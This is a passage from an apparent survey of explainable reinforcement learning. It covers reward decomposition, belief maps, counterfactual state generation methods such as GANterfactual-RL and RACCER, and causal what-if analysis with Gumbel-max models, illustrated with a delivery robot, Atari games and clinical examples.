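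*Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026), a survey of AI in radio communication, still presents drQ and these two kinds of explanation as the way to explain decisions by reward. They are hard to use mainly because the agent has to learn the components in training. Kim and colleagues avoid this by having a language model rewrite the reward program so that it returns each component separately. They then simulate the trained agent and add up the components as it acts. For the water tanks, this showed that the agent first corrected the level in one tank and only later in both together.

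If the reward has no parts, rewriting it does not make reward decomposition possible. For example, a game with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss has no separate rewards to compare, although a player may have many reasons for a move.

### Mapping the states that lie behind a value

Another way to explain an action value is to identify the future states it came from. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) prove that if an environment has more than one optimal policy, no method can reliably work out from a trained agent's values alone which future the agent expects.

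The proof uses a small example. From a starting state s₀, one action leads to state s₁ and the other to s₂. In each of these two states, the better of two actions earns 2 and the worse earns 1. There are no other rewards and no discounting, so both actions in s₀ are worth 2. The value of s₀ is therefore 2 whether the agent goes through s₁ or s₂, and nobody can tell from this value which of them the agent will visit.

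The proof relies on a tie, but values also lose information when there is no tie. A value of 2 may stand for a guaranteed reward of 2 or for an even chance of 4 or nothing. However, the theorem doesn't rule out every explanation of an already trained agent. Anyone with a simulator can run the policy and see which states it reaches, as van der Waa and colleagues do.

Yau and colleagues reply that a simulation shows what will happen now, which may differ from what the agent learned to expect. They trained a blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of recorded play. The agent came to overestimate its chance of going over 21 with another card, so it stopped too early. A simulation with properly shuffled cards would show the true chance, but it wouldn't explain why the agent stopped early.

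Their solution is to record the expected future during training. For every state and action, the agent keeps a map, H(s, a), of how many times it expects to visit each state-action pair from then on, with later visits discounted. Yau and colleagues call this a belief map. They update it together with the action values:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α (1ₛ,ₐ + γ H(s′, a*) − H(s, a))

Here a* is the highest-valued action in the next state s′, and 1ₛ,ₐ is a map with a 1 at the current state and action and 0 everywhere else. The rule is the same as Q-learning, except that it counts visits instead of rewards.

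The action value is the sum of the expected visits, each multiplied by its reward. Suppose the robot's map treats a slip as a separate state with a reward of −10. Crossing the bridge gives one visit at −5.8 and 0.3 expected visits to the slip state, so its value is −5.8 + 0.3 × (−10) = −8.8. Taking the road gives one visit at −6.5 and 0.1 expected visits to the slip state, so its value is −6.5 + 0.1 × (−10) = −7.5.

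A second theorem guarantees that the map and the values agree after every update, not just at the end of training. It holds if both are stored in tables that start at zero and the reward depends only on the state and action. The proof is by induction. At the start, all expected visits and values are zero, so they agree. Each update mixes old and new estimates in the same proportions in both tables, which preserves the agreement.

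To explain why the agent chose one action over another, Yau and colleagues subtract one action's map from the other's. They tried this in Taxi, a small grid in which the agent fetches a passenger and drives to a destination. At one point, the maps for the best and second-best actions showed two separate, equally good routes, as in the theorem. At another, the map for the second-best action showed the taxi stuck in the same place.

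However, subtracted maps can make the reason hard to find among the other differences. For the robot, the largest differences are one more trip along the road and one fewer across the bridge, which the customer already knows. Expected slips on the bridge fall by only 0.3. A map records how often the agent expects to visit each state but not how much each visit matters. Yau and colleagues note that their method can be combined with reward decomposition, and multiplying the map by the rewards would put the slips back among the main reasons.

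The map and the values are no longer guaranteed to agree when neural networks replace the tables. Networks start with random weights, so the two disagree before training begins, and the induction has no first step. During training, each network learns its own approximation, and the two may not match. A map could then show a different future from the one behind the agent's choice. Yau and colleagues warn that people might attribute the wrong intention to the agent and make harmful corrections. They found that maps from deep networks still gave useful insight, but their evidence is mainly example pictures.

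The belief map closely resembles the successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993 to help agents learn. *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features* (2026) describes how to compress the successor representation. The agent predicts the future totals of a few features instead of counting visits to every state-action pair. If the reward is a weighted sum of those features, the action value can still be recovered exactly. For the robot, one feature could be the number of slips. On the bridge, the expected number of slips is 0.3 and the weight is −10, so their product is −3, which is the slip component from the reward decomposition. With features chosen this way, the belief map and the reward decomposition give the same explanation.

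### Showing when each consequence arrives

An action value adds up rewards over time, so it also doesn't show when they arrive. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, recover the timing by predicting an expected outcome for each future step. If the outcome is an event, such as picking up a passenger, the prediction is the probability that it happens at that step. They learn the expected total over the next step, the next two steps, and so on, then take the difference between neighbouring totals and remove the discount to get the expected outcome at each step.

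The method was tested on a version of Taxi with limited fuel and a 10% chance that traffic will block any move. In one state the agent prefers to go south, and a user might ask why it doesn't go east. If it goes south, it will most likely pick up the passenger at step 2 and drop them off at step 7, but it has a chance of about 0.5 of running out of fuel at step 6. If it goes east, it refuels first, which takes time and extra moves. Running out of fuel is a serious risk either way, but the southern route earns its rewards sooner and in fewer moves. A designer who finds the 0.5 chance of running out alarming can see from this explanation that the penalty of 100 for doing so may be too low.

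Ruggeri and colleagues present the method as an answer to two weaknesses in the work of van der Waa and colleagues. The method needs no model of the environment, and it averages over all possible futures, so a 30% chance of a slip would show up as 0.3 instead of being left out. The explainer learns from recorded experience that includes actions the agent wouldn't normally choose, so it can also make predictions about foils.

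The worst errors in the predicted probabilities occur on foils, the actions that the agent hadn't chosen. Ruggeri and colleagues compared the predicted probabilities with exact ones and found mean squared errors of 0.0006 or less for every event. For actions that the agent had chosen, the largest single errors averaged between 0.12 and 0.28 across the six events. For actions it hadn't chosen, they ranged from about 0.2 to 0.78. Most answers would therefore be accurate, but answers about some foils could badly mislead the user. They suggest adding confidence intervals in future work, which would at least give the user some warning.

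*Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) uses a related idea for rewards alone. The agent's network predicts the next several expected rewards instead of one total. The reward doesn't have to be divided into components, so the method would work even for a game that gives a reward only for winning.

### What each method needs

The method often depends on what the person explaining the agent has access to. An engineer still designing an agent can change its training and split its reward into components, but a company that bought a finished agent may have only the policy and a simulator.

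| Method | Simulator or learned model | Reward with separate parts | Extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foil policy, van der Waa and colleagues | Yes | No | A new Q_I for each question |
| Reward decomposition, Juozapaitis and colleagues | No | Yes | Changes how the agent learns its values |
| Belief map, Yau and colleagues | No | No | Alongside the agent's own |
| Foils and rewards written as code, Kim and colleagues | Yes | Only to split the value | None |
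| Outcomes step by step, Ruggeri and colleagues | No | No | A separate explainer for the policy |

The methods also differ in which foils they can handle. Reward decomposition, belief maps and step-by-step outcomes all compare two first actions and assume that the agent follows its own policy afterwards. They can explain why the robot didn't turn onto the bridge, but not why it didn't cross the bridge and then ignore its usual route through the town, because that foil departs from the policy more than once. A foil policy can represent the whole plan, but van der Waa and colleagues' method requires a new one for each question, whereas trained components or maps can be used for any pair of actions straight away.

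Among the papers in Saulières's survey that explain an action by its expected outcomes, 16 describe the outcomes as states and 10 as rewards. States are easier to picture, while rewards show how much each consequence counted in the decision. Someone checking an agent for faults may benefit from having both a simulation and a belief map. If the blackjack agent's map shows it going over 21 far more often than it does in simulation, the engineer has found the error that made it too cautious.

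## How is a state found in which the agent would act differently?

Comparing action values explains a choice within the agent's present state, but a counterfactual explanation needs a different state, in which the agent would choose another action. For the delivery robot, a person can find one by hand in a minute because only two slip probabilities matter. An image from a video game has tens of thousands of pixel values, and almost every combination of them is noise that the game would never show. A computer search therefore needs an exact definition of a good counterfactual state and an efficient way to find one.

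### The search as an optimisation

An early definition is the loss function that Wachter and colleagues proposed for supervised learning, which Gajcin and Dusparic write as:

L(x′) = λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original input, x′ is a candidate replacement, f(x′) is the model's output for the candidate, and y′ is the output the questioner asked about. The first term is small if the candidate produces that output (validity), and the second is small if the candidate is close to the original (proximity). The weight λ balances the two. An agent's action is a category, not a number, so methods for agents either use the probability of the desired action or require that action and minimise the distance.

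With only these two terms, the resulting state may differ from the original in many small ways, or may be one that could never occur. Later methods therefore also aim to change few features (sparsity) and to produce a realistic state (plausibility).

These properties can conflict. For the robot to take the bridge, the gap between the two slip probabilities has to shrink by 0.13. An engineer could lower the bridge's probability by 0.13, or lower it by 0.065 and raise the road's by 0.065. The second state is closer in straight-line distance (0.092 against 0.13), but it changes two features, and "the bridge a little less icy and the road a little icier" is a clumsy explanation for a customer. If distance is the sum of the changes, the two states are equally close, and the first is preferable because it changes only one feature. The choice of distance measure can therefore determine which explanation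 customers get, even though they never see the measure. Gajcin and Dusparic found that methods for supervised learning measure similarity in so many ways that their results are hard to compare.

### When one state leads to another

Gajcin and Dusparic go through seven properties that researchers ask of counterfactuals in supervised learning and redefine each for agents.

| Property | For a single decision, such as a loan | For an agent |
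|---|---|---|
| Validity | The model gives the desired output | The agent takes the desired action, or follows the desired plan or policy |
| Proximity | The features are similar | The state is also few steps away, and goals and objectives are similar |
| Sparsity | Few features change | Few things change, but a new goal may cost more than a new feature |
| Actionability | Nothing changes that the person can't alter, such as country of origin | Nothing changes that the rules fix, such as the position of a target |
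| Plausibility | The case resembles the training data | There is no training set, so "realistic" needs another definition |
| Causality | Changes respect cause and effect: a new degree also means a higher age | The environment enforces this if the changes come about through actions |
| Recourse | The person gets a list of steps to take | The steps are actions that the environment allows |

A chess example illustrates the new meaning of proximity. The task was to find a position in which moving the piece on c4 to c8 would be the best move. An algorithm called FACE returned a board that looks very like the original and is plausible, since it obeys the rules of chess, but no series of legal moves leads to it from the original. FACE links similar examples in a data set and follows the shortest chain of links through regions where examples are common, but legal moves may not connect similar positions.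 A pawn can't move backwards, for instance, so two boards that differ by one square may be impossible to connect in one direction.

How much reachability matters depends on what the questioner wants. An unreachable chess position is useless as advice to a player who hopes to steer the game towards it, but someone who wants to know what the chess program responds to can learn from any legal position, reachable or not. Gajcin and Dusparic treat counterfactuals mainly as advice that a person can follow, and their case for reachability is much stronger for that use than for understanding a policy.

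Plausibility is harder to define. The obvious substitute for a training set is a record of the states the agent visits, but this record may not contain the right state if the explanation involves a different goal, because an agent pursuing its present goal has no reason to visit that state.

### Searching a compressed version of the agent's view

Olson and colleagues built the first method for reinforcement-learning agents, and applied it to Atari games. It searches among compressed descriptions of game images and then turns the best one back into an image. Gajcin and Dusparic describe it, as do Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*. First it cuts the agent's own network in two. All the layers except the last, together called A, turn the image s into a list of numbers, A(s). The last layer, π, turns these numbers into a probability for each action. Olson and colleagues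 then train several further networks:

- An encoder, E, compresses the image into a code that should contain nothing about the agent's action.
- A discriminator, D, tries to guess the action from that code. E learns to leave D as uncertain as possible.
- A generator, G, rebuilds the image from the code and the agent's action probabilities.
- A Wasserstein autoencoder, a pair of networks called E_w and D_w, compresses A(s) further and expands it again.

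Because the code lacks information about the action, G has to get that information from the action probabilities. If someone swaps in different probabilities, G should redraw whatever goes with the choice of action and leave the rest alone. However, probabilities that someone simply makes up, such as 100% for "left", may be unlike anything the agent ever produces, and G then draws unrealistic images. The autoencoder is there to find probabilities that the agent could realistically produce. The search looks for a compressed point z close to the original one:

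minimise ‖z − E_w(A(s))‖² subject to a′ being the most probable action under π(D_w(z))

A strict condition is awkward for gradient descent, which improves z in small steps, so the method replaces it with a second term:

minimise ‖z − E_w(A(s))‖² + log(1 − p), where p is the probability of a′ under π(D_w(z))

The logarithm falls from −0.69 when p is 0.5 to −2.30 when p is 0.9. The search can therefore add up to 1.61 of squared distance to raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.9, even though a′ may already have been the most probable action at 0.5. The result can be further from the original than the strict version's result. Finally, G generates the counterfactual image from the original code E(s) and the new action probabilities.

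The search confirms that the agent's last layer would choose a′ from the expanded numbers, but the whole agent might not choose a′ when shown the finished image, because G learned only to rebuild images. The method also needs access to the inside of the agent's network, so people who can only observe what the agent does can't use it.

### Translating one action's states into another's

Huber and colleagues train a network to generate the counterfactual state directly instead of searching for it. They group states into domains by the action the agent takes, so all the "left" states form one domain and all the "right" states another. Generating a counterfactual then resembles the image-processing problem of turning a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra without changing the field behind it. They adapt StarGAN, an architecture for translating images between several domains.

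The generator G receives a state s and a desired action a′ and returns an altered state, G(s, a′). A discriminator judges whether a state comes from the real game and which action the agent would take in it. Training rewards the generator for images that look real to the discriminator and that the discriminator assigns to a′. A third term sends each image there and back:

‖s − G(G(s, a′), a)‖₁

The generator turns a "left" state into a "right" state and then back into a "left" state, with a penalty for every pixel that differs from the original. The penalty discourages changes that don't affect the action.

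In one example, Pac-Man goes left instead of taking the shortest route to a pill in the top right corner. A viewer can't tell whether the agent is avoiding a ghost or has failed to notice the route. In the counterfactual state, the ghost is gone and the agent goes right, which suggests it was avoiding the ghost.

The method needs only a collection of states labelled with the agent's actions, so it works for any agent. How the states are collected matters because a trained agent repeats a few good routes and uses some actions far more than others. Huber and colleagues made the agent move at random a fifth of the time to reach more varied states, then threw out the randomly chosen actions, removed duplicates and evened out the number of examples per action. When they skipped these steps for one agent, validity fell from 0.59 to 0.45.

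They compared their method with that of Olson and colleagues on five agents. Validity is the share of images for which the agent took the desired action. Sparsity here is the share of pixel values that stayed the same, so higher is better.

| Agent | Validity: Huber | Validity: Olson | Sparsity: Huber | Sparsity: Olson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, ordinary score | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.33 |
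| Pac-Man, rewarded only for power pills | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| Pac-Man, rewarded for surviving | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Space Invaders, normal | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Space Invaders, can't see its own cannon | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

An action drawn at random would match the desired one 20% of the time for the Pac-Man agents, which had five actions, and 17% of the time for the Space Invaders agents, which had six. The older method did little better than this on four of the five agents. Huber and colleagues think this is because nothing in its training links the finished pixels to the action. Their own method is clearly better but still fails on 30% to 54% of images.

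Part of the reason may be that the agent takes no part in the training. The discriminator learns to imitate the agent's choices, and the generator learns to produce images that satisfy the discriminator. Where the imitation is wrong, an image can satisfy the discriminator without changing the real agent's action.

Proximity, the average similarity of pixel values, differs little between the two methods, with all scores between 0.992 and 0.998. It is a poor measure of whether a viewer would consider a change small, because a ghost covers so little of the screen that one can disappear and the image will still score almost 1.

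### Searching the agent's possible futures

Gajcin and Dusparic (2024), in *RACCER*, avoid drawing states altogether. Their method starts from the present state x and looks for a sequence of actions, A, that leads to a state x′ in which the agent chooses a′. Every state it finds is plausible and reachable, because the environment itself produced it. The user also gets the route as well as the destination. The method scores each sequence on three quantities, all of which should be low:

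- Reachability is the number of actions in A, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
- Fidelity is 1 minus the probability that the agent itself would take all the actions in A.
- Stochastic uncertainty is 1 minus the probability that the agent chooses a′ at the end of A, given that chance events may intervene on the way.

The loss is their weighted sum, with equal weights in the experiments. In one test environment, an agent on a five-by-five board has to shoot a dragon, which requires a clear line between them. Trees and walls block the way. The agent can remove them, but they may grow back or be rebuilt, so a new tree may block the line of fire by the end of an eight-move sequence meant to clear it. RACCER estimates this risk by running each sequence ten times and counting how often the agent ends up choosing a′.

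The number of possible sequences multiplies with every step, so RACCER explores them selectively:

1. It starts a tree with the present state as its root.
2. It walks down the tree, favouring actions that have led to low losses but giving some preference to those it has seldom tried.
3. When it reaches the end of a branch, it tries every available action there and adds the resulting states. If chance affects an action, it samples several outcomes.
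4. It scores the new states and passes the results back up the tree to guide the next walk.
5. After 300 rounds, it discards every state in which the agent doesn't choose a′ and returns the remaining state with the lowest loss.

Gajcin and Dusparic justify fidelity, the least obvious of the three quantities, with the example of an agent that can open a door with a red or a blue key and prefers the blue one. The explanation "It would have gone to the door if it had collected the red key" is true but misleading, because the agent wouldn't have collected that key.

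To compute this measure, RACCER converts action values into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to e raised to the action value. For the delivery robot, this gives the road 0.79 and the bridge 0.21, although the robot always takes the road. If the designers had used a reward unit one-tenth the size, every action value would be ten times larger, and the bridge's probability would be about two in a million. The robot would behave the same way, but the explanation might change.

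Fidelity can also count against the most natural answer. Suppose the robot could wait at the fork until the ice melted, but its policy gives waiting a very low value. The state with a dry bridge is then one action away and explains the choice well. RACCER would still give it a worse score because the robot is unlikely to wait.

Gajcin and Dusparic tested RACCER against GANterfactual-RL on the dragon board and on Frozen Lake, a small grid with slippery squares.

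| Fully trained agent | GANterfactual-RL, dragon | RACCER, dragon | GANterfactual-RL, lake | RACCER, lake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 100% | 75.4% | 100% | 80.75% |
| States that obey the rules | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Validity | 0.58 | 1.0 | 0.46 | 1.0 |
| Share of features changed | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

Some of RACCER's lead comes from its design. Its validity is perfect because it discards every invalid state. It also scored far better on reachability, but GANterfactual-RL received the worst possible score whenever its state didn't appear in a search tree of limited depth. The last row is stronger evidence for RACCER, because only GANterfactual-RL tries to change few features. Gajcin and Dusparic suspect that GANterfactual-RL did worse because it was designed for images, not small boards.

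RACCER left 123 of 500 questions about the dragon unanswered. In 80 of those cases, a well-trained agent would never take the action in question. For example, the agent never needs to move left if the dragon is in the rightmost column. GANterfactual-RL produces a picture even for such questions. Reporting that no such situation exists seems more useful, provided that the program can distinguish this from a search that stopped too early, as happened in the other 43 cases.

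The gap widened for agents that had trained for only a tenth of the time, which are the ones a developer most needs to debug. On Frozen Lake, GANterfactual-RL's validity fell from 0.46 to 0.20. A partly trained agent acts partly at random, so the states where it goes left differ less from the states where it goes right. RACCER's answers stayed valid, but it found one for only 43.5% of the questions.

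### Forwards, backwards and "even if"

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* adds two versions of RACCER that replace the tree search with an evolutionary algorithm, NSGA-II. The algorithm starts with a population of action sequences, combines and alters them at random, and keeps the best of each generation. It compares sequences on each of the three quantities separately instead of adding them into one loss. It keeps a sequence if no other is at least as good on all three and better on one, and it prefers sequences that differ from one another. The user can then see several counterfactual states, such as one that is quick to reach and another that is more certain. In a simulated bike-sharing system, both versions were faster than the tree search.

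RACCER-Advance searches forward from the present state for possible future states in which the agent would decide differently. RACCER-Rewind goes back a fixed number of steps and tries other actions from there. For the robot, Advance might find the prefactual that it would take the bridge after an hour's wait. Rewind might find a counterfactual in the everyday sense, that the robot would have taken the bridge if it had made its other deliveries first and reached the fork at noon. All versions need an environment that a program can reset to any chosen state. The bike-sharing simulation lacked this function, so the researchers had to add it. For a robot on a real street, the search would have to run in a simulator because the street can't be reset.

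The same kind of search can find semifactuals, which are changes that leave the action unchanged. An example is "Even if the bridge's slip probability had been 0.2, the robot would still have taken the road." Together with the counterfactual at just under 0.17, this shows the customer roughly where the decision changes. Gajcin, Jeromela and Dusparic (2024), in *Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, search for semifactuals with NSGA-II, both forwards and backwards. They require the same action and prefer states that are few steps away, that the agent's policy is likely to lead to, and that come about through unlikely events. They also favour paths on which the action could easily have changed, since "even if you had earned less, the bank would have refused you" is uninformative. On Frozen Lake they found a semifactual for every state they tried, compared with 80% for a method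 from supervised learning, but a user study found no significant difference between the methods.

### Running a world model in reverse

A world model is a network that learns to predict the next state from the current state and an action. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) adds a reverse world model to DreamerV3, an agent that learns its own world model. The user names the action that the agent should have taken, which also implies a next state. The reverse world model uses both to predict the preceding state, and a decoder turns that prediction into an image. The image is meant to show how the world would have had to look for the agent to choose the user's action.

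The reverse model learns from the agent's stored experience, which records each state with the action that led to it and the state before that action. Suppose the customer asks about the bridge. The implied next state is the robot on an icy bridge, and the true state before it is the robot at the fork with an icy bridge ahead. A perfect reverse model could be useless here, because it could return that state, in which the robot chose the road. The model helps only if it draws on what usually came before a crossing. If the robot crossed mostly when the bridge was dry, the model may reconstruct a dry bridge. The explanation then depends on what the agent happened to experience, and someone still has to show the agent the reconstructed state to find out whether it would take the bridge.

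### Does the image test the agent or the generator?

That check takes little computation for any method that draws states, and a program could withhold the images that fail it. With Huber and colleagues' method, this would leave between 46% and 70% of the images. But an image that passes can still mislead. If a ghost disappears and faint smudges appear elsewhere, the viewer will attribute the new action to the ghost's disappearance, although the agent may have reacted to the smudges. For the Pac-Man agent with the ordinary score, 27% of pixel values changed on average, far more than removing one ghost would change. Some participants in Huber and colleagues' study complained about such artefacts.

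The cycle-consistency loss, which trains the generator to recover the original image after changing it, may encourage the generator to leave traces of the original in the changed image. If the generator removes a ghost, it needs some trace of where the ghost was to redraw it in exactly the right place.

An image from which the generator had removed Pac-Man would be even worse. The agent's network would return an action for it, as it does for any input, but this state never occurs in the game, so the action would not be evidence of how the agent plays.

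The check itself is also imperfect. Atari agents receive the last four frames, which show which way things are moving. Huber and colleagues' generator produces only one frame, and they chose the most recent because it usually influences the decision most. They copy this frame four times before giving it to the agent, so everything on the screen appears to stand still. An agent that changes its action may be reacting to the sudden lack of movement.

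There is some evidence that the images reflect how the agent makes its choices. One of the Space Invaders agents couldn't see its own cannon, so changes to the cannon could not affect its choices. In Huber and colleagues' example images, the generator moved the cannon for the normal agent but not for the flawed one. The researchers knew about the flaw in advance, so they could check the images against it, but a few images of one conspicuous defect don't show that the method would reveal a subtler one.

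Growing spheres, a method from supervised learning, includes a step that could help narrow down the cause. After finding a counterfactual, it restores the features to their original values one at a time, smallest changes first, as long as the output stays changed. The same could be done with patches of a game image. If the agent still goes right once every smudge is gone, the missing ghost is a much better explanation.

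If researchers can edit a game's internal state, they don't need a generator. They can remove a ghost, leave everything else unchanged, and see what the agent does. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020) used such edits to test claims others had drawn from saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that seem to influence a decision. In Breakout, for example, Greydanus and colleagues had seen the highlights fall on the top of the brick wall while the agent dug a tunnel through it, and inferred that the agent was attending to the rewards above. Atrey and colleagues concluded in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* that saliency maps can suggest what an agent responds to but don't establish it. Huber and colleagues cite the paper as one of their reasons for doubting that the maps faithfully represent an agent's reasoning.

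An explanation suggested by a generated image should also be tested in the game itself. If the ghost is missing from the image, there is good reason to suspect that it matters to the agent's choice, and deleting it from the game would show whether it does in that state. Editing the game directly can't entirely replace the generator, because someone has to think of the right edit, and the cause may be a combination of objects that nobody would think to change together.

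## How is "what would have happened instead?" answered?

A counterfactual state is one in which the agent would have chosen a different action. People also want to know what would have happened if the agent had taken a different action in the state it was actually in. Suppose a dispatcher overruled the delivery robot and sent it over the bridge, where it slipped. The customer asks whether it would also have slipped on the road.

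If the customer is asking about road trips on frosty mornings in general, simulating new trips shows that the robot slips on one in ten. If they are asking about this particular morning, they need a causal counterfactual, in which the robot takes the other route but the same chance events occur.

Both kinds of answer are fairly rare. Saulières lists only six works that compare an agent's sequence of actions with an altered one. Five of them compare the rewards of the two sequences, and the sixth compares the types of risk.

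### Simulating the alternative afresh

To simulate the alternative, a program resets the simulator to the state in question, forces the other action, and then follows the agent's own policy. The customer can learn very little from one rollout. Even ten rollouts of the road have a 35% chance of including no slips. With 1,000, the share of slips will usually be between 0.08 and 0.12. If the program uses a learned world model instead of a simulator, errors also build up as the rollouts get longer.

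Fresh rollouts suit a dispatcher choosing tomorrow's route, because nobody knows what chance events tomorrow will bring. They are less suited to reviewing something that has already gone wrong. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, give the example of medical malpractice, where a court has to decide whether proper care would have prevented the injury. How this patient responded is evidence about how another treatment would have gone, so a survival rate for similar patients doesn't settle the question.

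### Keeping the luck the same

A structural causal model makes "the same luck" precise. It treats the next state as a fixed function of the present state, the action and a chance factor U:

next state = f(state, action, U)

U stands for everything the state leaves out, such as black ice or a worn tyre. Once U is fixed, nothing is random. The model also needs a probability distribution for U, chosen so that the function reproduces the transition probabilities of the Markov decision process.

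The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides the calculation of a causal counterfactual into three steps:

1. Abduction: use what happened to infer which values of U are likely.
2. Action: replace the agent's action with the alternative.
3. Prediction: apply the function to the new action and the inferred values of U.

For the robot, let U be a single number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, where a low number means a slippery morning. The robot slips on the bridge if U is below 0.3 and on the road if U is below 0.1, which gives the right probability for each route. Since the robot slipped on the bridge, U must have been below 0.3. If we switch the route to the road, the robot slips only if U was below 0.1, which has probability 0.1/0.3, or one third.

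So the customer learns that the road would have been more than three times as dangerous as usual this morning. The expected return on the road falls from −7.5 to about −9.8, still much better than the −15.8 the robot got on the bridge.

### Why more data would not settle the answer

The common threshold was an assumption, and it implies that the robot would slip on the bridge whenever it would slip on the road. Other assumptions fit the robot's record equally well. With two routes, there are four kinds of morning: the robot would slip on both, on neither, only on the road, or only on the bridge. A causal model must include how often each kind occurs.

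| What would happen on each route | Common threshold | Unrelated luck | One gritting lorry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip on both | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Slip on the bridge only | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Slip on the road only | 0 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| No slip on either | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Chance of a slip on the road, given one on the bridge | 1/3 | 0.1 | 0 |

In the last column, the town has one lorry, which always grits at least one of the two routes, so they are never both slippery. In every column, the robot slips on 30% of bridge trips and 10% of road trips. We could not work out which column is correct from a longer record, because the robot never takes both routes on the same morning. The chance that it would slip on both routes on a given morning can be anything from 0 to 0.1, so the answer to the customer's question can be anything from 0 to one third. Statisticians say that the counterfactual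 is not identifiable.

The range isn't always a problem. Here the road's expected return lies between −6.5 and −9.8, so the road would have been better whichever model is true. In the opposite case, the robot takes the road and slips, and the customer asks about the bridge. The data then allow any probability from 0 to 1 that the robot would have slipped there too. But even if it had, its return would have been −15.8 instead of −16.5, because the bridge uses less time and energy. In hindsight the bridge would have been better under every model, although the road was the right choice given what the robot knew. Tsirtsis and colleagues make the same point about human decisions, that a sequence of actions can turn out worse than an alternative even if an optimal policy chose it. A what-if answer that uses hindsight is therefore a poor test of whether the agent decided well.

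### Choosing one model by assumption

If an action has more than two possible outcomes, models that fit the data equally well can give plainly odd answers. Oberst and Sontag illustrate this with four outcomes, whose probabilities are 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2 under the action taken, and 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 under the alternative. One way to build a causal model is to lay the outcomes end to end on a line from 0 to 1, each as long as its probability, and let a random number pick one. If outcome 2 occurred and the outcomes lie in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the alternative action would have led to outcome 3. If outcomes 3 and 4 swap places, it would have led to outcome 4.

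Outcome 3 is a strange answer, because the alternative action makes it less likely and leaves the probability of outcome 2 unchanged. To exclude such answers, Oberst and Sontag propose a condition called counterfactual stability, under which another outcome can replace the observed one only if the alternative action multiplies its probability by a larger factor than the observed outcome's. The factor is 1 for outcome 2, about 0.83 for outcome 3 and 2.5 for outcome 4, so the condition allows outcome 4 but not outcome 3.

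They then give a model that always satisfies the condition, the Gumbel-max model. It draws a separate random number g for each possible outcome, from a distribution named after the mathematician Emil Gumbel, and selects the outcome with the largest value of

log(probability of the outcome) + g

This reproduces any set of probabilities. To compute a counterfactual, a program draws sets of random numbers, keeps those that would have produced the observed outcome, swaps in the probabilities for the alternative action, and checks which outcome now ranks highest.

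With only two outcomes, the Gumbel-max model reduces to the common threshold. The robot slips if the random number for "slip" exceeds the one for "no slip" by more than 0.85 on the bridge or 2.20 on the road. So on every morning when it would slip on the road, it would also slip on the bridge, and the answer is again one third. Oberst and Sontag prove that stability implies this whenever there are two actions and two outcomes.

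The robot gets this answer only if "slipped" is the same state on both routes. If the designers recorded "slipped on the bridge" and "slipped on the road" as different states, each would have its own random number, and the two routes would share only the number for "no slip". The slip on the bridge would then be weaker evidence about the road, and the answer would drop to about 0.16. If "no slip" were also a different state on each route, the slip would give no information about the road, and the answer would be 0.1. The causal claim therefore depends on how the designers labelled the states, since the weather and the robot are the same in all three cases.

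Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that no data can distinguish their model from the alternatives. They use it to find faults in a policy rather than to settle what would have happened. In one experiment, they simulated the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with four vital signs and three treatments. A well-informed policy treated 1,000 patients. They then hid the patients' glucose levels and diabetes status, learned a model from the remaining data, and trained a new policy on that model.

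The new policy looked better than the old one under two standard methods of estimating performance from the records, but it did much worse in fresh simulations. The counterfactual estimate was equally optimistic, but it also paired each real patient with an imagined course of treatment. For about 10% of the patients, the record ended in death but the model predicted that the new policy would most likely have saved them. In one such case, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The model predicted a quick discharge because it had no information about glucose. The counterfactual was false, but a doctor with the full chart could spot the mistake.

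### Finding the few actions that mattered

A reviewer usually has no particular alternative in mind and wants to know which decisions, taken differently, would have helped most. Tsirtsis and colleagues search for the best alternative sequence that differs from the observed one in at most k actions. Without this limit, the search might return a completely different course of treatment, which would teach a therapist little about the decisions they made.

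The method first uses the Gumbel-max model to work out counterfactual transition probabilities for each step. These are the probabilities of each next state under another action, given what really happened at that step. It then works backwards from the end. Let h(s, r, c) be the highest average reward obtainable over the last r steps, starting from state s, with c changes still allowed:

h(s, r, c) = the larger of
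 R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′, r − 1, c)
 R(s, b) + Σ P(s′ | s, b) h(s′, r − 1, c − 1)

Here a is the action observed at that step, b is the best of the other actions, R is the reward, and P is the counterfactual transition probability. The sums run over the possible next states s′. Keeping the observed action leaves c, the number of remaining changes, the same, and replacing it reduces c by 1. Once c reaches 0, only the observed actions are available.

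This technique, dynamic programming, avoids trying each sequence separately. With 20 steps, 11 possible actions and up to three changes, there are more than 1.1 million alternative sequences. The amount of computation in the backward calculation grows in proportion to n²mTk, for n states, m actions, T steps and k changes. With five states, that product is 16,500. The result is a policy, because chance still affects the imagined course of events. The policy may recommend different changes depending on how events unfold, but never more than k. Tsirtsis and colleagues prove that it is optimal under their causal model.

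They applied the method to a clinical trial of cognitive behavioural therapy for depression. The data covered 73 patients who attended 10 to 20 weekly sessions. At each session, the therapist chose one of 11 themes, and a questionnaire measured the severity of the patient's symptoms, which the researchers grouped into five levels. The reward was higher for milder symptoms.

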